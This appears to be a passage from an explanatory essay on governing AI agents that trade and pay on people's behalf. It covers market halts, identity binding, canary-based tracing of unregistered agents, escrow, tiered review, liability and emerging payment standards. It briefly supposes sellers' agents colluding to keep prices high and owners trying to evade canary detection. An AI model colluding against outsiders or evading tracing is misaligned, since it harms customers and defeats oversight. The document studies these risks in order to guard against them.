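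A central authority is more useful when agents act quickly. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading programs probably did not cause the crash, but they contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. A trader that paused alone could have lost money to those that kept trading, whereas a market-wide halt stops everyone at once. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar powers over groups of AI agents, such as compulsory pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour passes a threshold, and limits on how many agents may interact.

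An authority can also refuse to enforce a harmful contract, such as an agreement between two sellers' agents to keep prices high. The freedom to switch platforms helps protect the parties to a contract from a greedy broker, but it doesn't protect outsiders such as the sellers' customers, because the sellers can look for a platform that will enforce their agreement.

Central authorities also have well-known weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues review criticism of government "missions", in which the state directs effort towards a large social goal. Officials may define the goal too simply, favour particular companies or damage one aim while pursuing another. Tomašev and colleagues treat markets and central oversight as compatible, and propose testing combinations of the two on limited tasks, such as managing a university campus's energy supply, where a failed experiment would do much less damage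 than in a national economy.

### What enforcement needs

Consider what it would take to enforce the 1.5 fine from the Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents with different owners.

The enforcer first has to know whose agent defected. Otherwise, an owner could abandon an agent after it defects and start again with a new one. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent. A trusted intermediary could keep that identity private and release it only for a good reason, such as a legal claim.

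*Who Owns This Agent? (2026)* describes a way to trace agents that were not registered in advance. An investigator plants distinctive content, known as a canary, where the agent will come across it, and the company that supplies the agent searches its records for that content. Distinctive wording identified agents almost perfectly when their owners were not trying to avoid detection. If owners do try, the investigator can put the signal in the meaning of the text, so that it survives paraphrasing and removing it makes the agent worse at its task. The method relies on the supplier's records, so it is likely to be much less useful against an agent that runs on its owner's computer.

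The enforcer also needs a reliable record of what happened. Tomašev and colleagues propose ledgers that nobody can secretly alter and standard logs that investigators can follow. The ledger can show that 1.5 units moved from A to B, but not that the river is clean. Chan and colleagues describe the same limitation in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. If payment depends on something in the physical world, the program needs a trustworthy source of information about it, and whoever controls that source has power over the contract.

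A detailed record can also expose private information that others could exploit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which prove cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A buyer's agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its whole budget, so the seller couldn't raise the price to match.

An identified defector may still refuse to pay or have no money left. Escrow avoids this by having each agent deposit 1.5 units before play starts. If A alone defects, the escrow holder gives A's deposit to B. Escrow would also have stopped the customers in Sajja and Zimmermann's experiment from keeping the last payment once the food had arrived. However, an agent with 100 such contracts open would have 150 units tied up in deposits, so escrow favours owners with plenty of cash.

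Escrow also requires somebody to decide when to release the money. Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of review:

1. Automated overseers watch transactions as they happen, enforce simple rules and flag suspected fraud.
2. An automated adjudicator can freeze a transaction or account while it collects evidence.
3. Human experts decide the cases that are most complex, unusual or important.

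If the decision comes too late, someone may need to reverse a transaction. Chan and colleagues note that sellers may resist this because refunds make their income harder to predict, though US law already lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges. Easy reversals also create moral hazard, because developers and users have less reason to supervise an agent if someone else bears the cost of its mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest treating reversals as insurance, where users pay premiums and a share of each loss.

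An agent can cause far more harm than its deposit covers, so some person or company has to be liable for the rest. Hammond and colleagues explain that the law often holds people liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, the victim may have nobody to sue. When several agents cause harm together, a court must also divide the responsibility. Existing law partly addresses this through joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full loss from any one of the responsible parties.

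Tomašev and colleagues would treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, as the law treats a corporation. Victims would then not have to work out which agent was at fault. But a group of agents formed for one job may lack the assets and directors that a corporation usually has, so group liability would still need deposits, insurance or an owner who can pay.

### Who writes the rules for agent payments

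In late 2026, companies are writing many of these rules. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar reports that agents already book travel, negotiate terms and complete purchases for people. He heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops online sign-in standards. He argues that there is still no reliable way to confirm who is behind an agent's purchase, and calls for cryptographic proof that a person authorised the purchase and set limits on what the agent could do.

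PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which the major card networks own, is developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is moving to those who decide what software that makes payments may do.

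Retailers and technology companies are also writing rules. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists eight developers of an open standard: Sierra, Meta, Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. These businesses have good reason to make agents easy to use, but less reason to help those agents find a better deal elsewhere.

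These standards may not leave one company in control. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies are trying to make their agent protocols work together. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS expects several protocols to handle different parts of a transaction, with no single winner. In the broker model, a second route helps only if it offers better terms. Compatible protocols could make it easier to switch between payment companies, but they won't produce much competition if the companies all charge similar fees.

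Proof of authorisation also deals with only part of the incentive problem. It can show that a user allowed an agent to spend up to $500 on a flight, but not that the agent looked for the cheapest one. A platform that earns a percentage of each sale gains nothing from a lower price unless it leads to more sales.

Well-designed market rules can work differently from how theory predicts once agents use them. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is always a best strategy. But Hammond and colleagues cite work by Paes Leme and colleagues showing that automated bidders in such auctions can keep changing their bids without settling on their true values. A platform or regulator therefore needs to test its rules with the kinds of agents that will trade under them.

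Governments have not yet agreed on who pays when an agent's purchase goes wrong. In November 2026, an Asian payments industry association began a 12-month programme to recommend policies for Singapore, India, Vietnam, Japan, Australia and Korea, whose approaches to liability and trust increasingly differ (Bacudo, 2026, *Asia payments group launches AI commerce working group*). Where the law is unclear, payment companies' terms may determine who bears the loss.
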